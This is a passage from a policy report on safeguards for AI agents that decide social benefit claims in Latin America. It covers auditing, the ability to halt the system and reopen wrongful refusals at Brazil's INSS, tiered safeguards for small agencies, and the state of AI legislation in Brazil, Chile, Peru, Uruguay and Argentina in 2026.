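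Qualified auditors may be hard to find. In a survey that Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite, only 37% of people who said they worked in algorithmic auditing had ever taken part in an audit. Schmitz and colleagues found no well-established framework for auditing agents. A contract signed now would partly pay auditors to develop their methods, and the first reports may be poor.

Lighter assessments are a useful start. Most of Eticas's assessments in Africa and Asia Pacific covered systems at an early stage, when changes were cheap. For a tool that estimates coffee yields in Uganda, Eticas recommended balancing men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before any release. But making such changes gave the teams behind these systems no advantage in bidding for contracts. A government could change that by scoring bidders on whether they had fixed the faults an assessor found.

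### A tested way to stop the system and reopen decisions

When the government dropped the rule on declared work, people whom INSS had already refused still had to apply again, appeal or sue. An agency that uses an AI agent needs to be able to stop it and find every decision a fault may have affected, so the agency should store the ground, the evidence and the model version with each decision. If the agent turned out to misread one type of employer's letter, staff could then list every claim that included such a letter and decide those claims again, even if the supplier had withdrawn the old model.

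INSS already reopens claims automatically after four kinds of technical fault, so it has part of the system needed to reopen wrongful refusals. No agency in the region is known to have reopened a large group of them this way. Rereading the 51,883 automatic maternity refusals of 2022 would be affordable. At ten minutes each, it would take about 8,650 hours, or nine full-time officials for six months.

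Stopping the agent takes far more staff time than reopening its decisions. INSS's software decided about 90,600 claims a month for six benefits in the first half of 2025. If each took an official half an hour, handling them manually would require roughly 290 full-time staff, or 1.6% of the institute's active workforce. Without those staff, the queue would grow by 90,600 claims a month, and managers would be reluctant to stop the system even when they suspected a serious fault.

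A partial stop is easier to use than a full one. Managers could switch off one ground of refusal, or all refusals, while grants continued. They should practise this on ordinary working days, because officials who haven't decided a maternity claim for three years will be slow when they suddenly have thousands to decide. The farm-advice platform mentioned above had no plan for responding to AI incidents, although its developers had been careful about accuracy.

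### What a small agency can afford

INSS can spare fifty officials more easily than Flores, a small Uruguayan department, can spare one. Asking Flores to build all of these safeguards around Inés, its assistant for questions and procedures, would be unreasonable. The table lists suggested minimum safeguards based on what an agent has permission to do. Each row adds to the rows above it.

| The agent may | Additional safeguards |
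|---|---|
| Answer questions | Tell users it is a machine, check a random sample of answers, practise switching it off |
| Read personal records | Limit access to each case, keep logs outside the agency |
| Grant or pay | Sample the grants, tell people about disputed amounts |
| Propose a refusal or the end of a payment | Approved grounds, a hearing, a decision by an official, a published audit, a way to reopen decisions |
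| Trigger a police stop | A working oversight body first, a check against the court's file |

A small agency can therefore save most of the cost by giving its agent fewer powers. Several agencies could also share one product, with a national body auditing it for all of them. Uruguay's presidency authorised an agreement between UNESCO and the national planning and budget office to train officials from all 19 departments in responsible AI use. The training may help officials question a supplier, but it won't give each department an auditor.

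### What the law requires in December 2026

Most of these safeguards are still voluntary. Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill on 10 December 2024 that would impose duties according to a system's risk to people's lives and fundamental rights (Brasil de Fato, 2024). A committee of the Chamber of Deputies then held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote to seek an agreement with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The bill still had the same rapporteur in late August (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*, 2026), and the Chamber does not appear to have voted since. For now, INSS claimants rely on existing rules, such as the right to request a review under Article 20 of the data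 protection law and TCU's order on disputed pension amounts.

Chile's bill is also in its second chamber, the Senate. A committee approved it in general in November, sending it to the full Senate for a vote, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley*. The bill would create a body with power to audit high-risk systems and impose fines. It would also ban live facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions, and set stricter duties for AI in education, employment, health and public order. CNN Chile doesn't list social benefits among those areas, so it is unclear whether a system like INSS's would face the stricter duties.

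The bill may change a great deal before it passes. President José Antonio Kast's government wants to replace the bill's European-style approach with a lighter one that encourages investment (T13, *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley*, 2026). Experts told Corvalán that the difficulty would be cutting bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected (*Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*, 2026). Others in the government then raised technical, legal and budgetary objections to the science minister's draft (Cooperativa, *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA*, 2026). The government had not filed its replacement text when the committee voted, and the provisional deadline for amendments was 4 December.

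Chile's new data protection law was due to take effect this month. In October a Senate committee backed a bill to delay it until December 2027, partly to give public bodies time to adapt (Senado de Chile, *Protección de datos personales*, 2026). It is unclear whether Congress passed the delay in time.

Peru is ahead of both countries. It passed Law 31814 on AI in July 2023 and issued the law's implementing regulation, Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM, in September 2025. The regulation prohibits some uses of AI and requires human supervision of high-risk ones.

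Uruguay's planned decree would require the state to disclose when it uses AI, according to Caras y Caretas' *El Estado deberá decir cuándo usa inteligencia artificial*. On 25 November, la diaria reported that the digital government agency was still preparing its proposal for the executive. Disclosure would tell Ana that an agent handled her claim, but she would also need to know which fact decided it. An existing decree on testing environments for AI and data, published by Presidencia de Uruguay, lists accountability and audit among its principles, but these appear in the recitals, which don't by themselves oblige anyone to audit a system.

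Argentina has guidance rather than a general law. In June 2026 its national internal audit office, SIGEN, published a 16-page guide for federal bodies that use AI, according to Inversor Latam's *Argentina controlará el uso de IA en el Estado* (2026). The province of Buenos Aires has stricter formal rules. El Cronista reports that the province has a compulsory register and requires an impact assessment before a public body uses a high-risk system, a category that includes biometric identification and uses in public administration.

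A protocol from the province of Santa Fe (Gobierno de Santa Fe, 2025) expressly covers "agentic AI" tools that officials can use to automate decisions and actions, including on platforms such as ChatGPT, and it includes a principle of human supervision. But it regulates officials as users and excludes the design and deployment of institutional systems. A ministry that bought an agent to decide benefit claims would apparently not have to follow the protocol, even though a clerk who built one in ChatGPT to sort those claims would.
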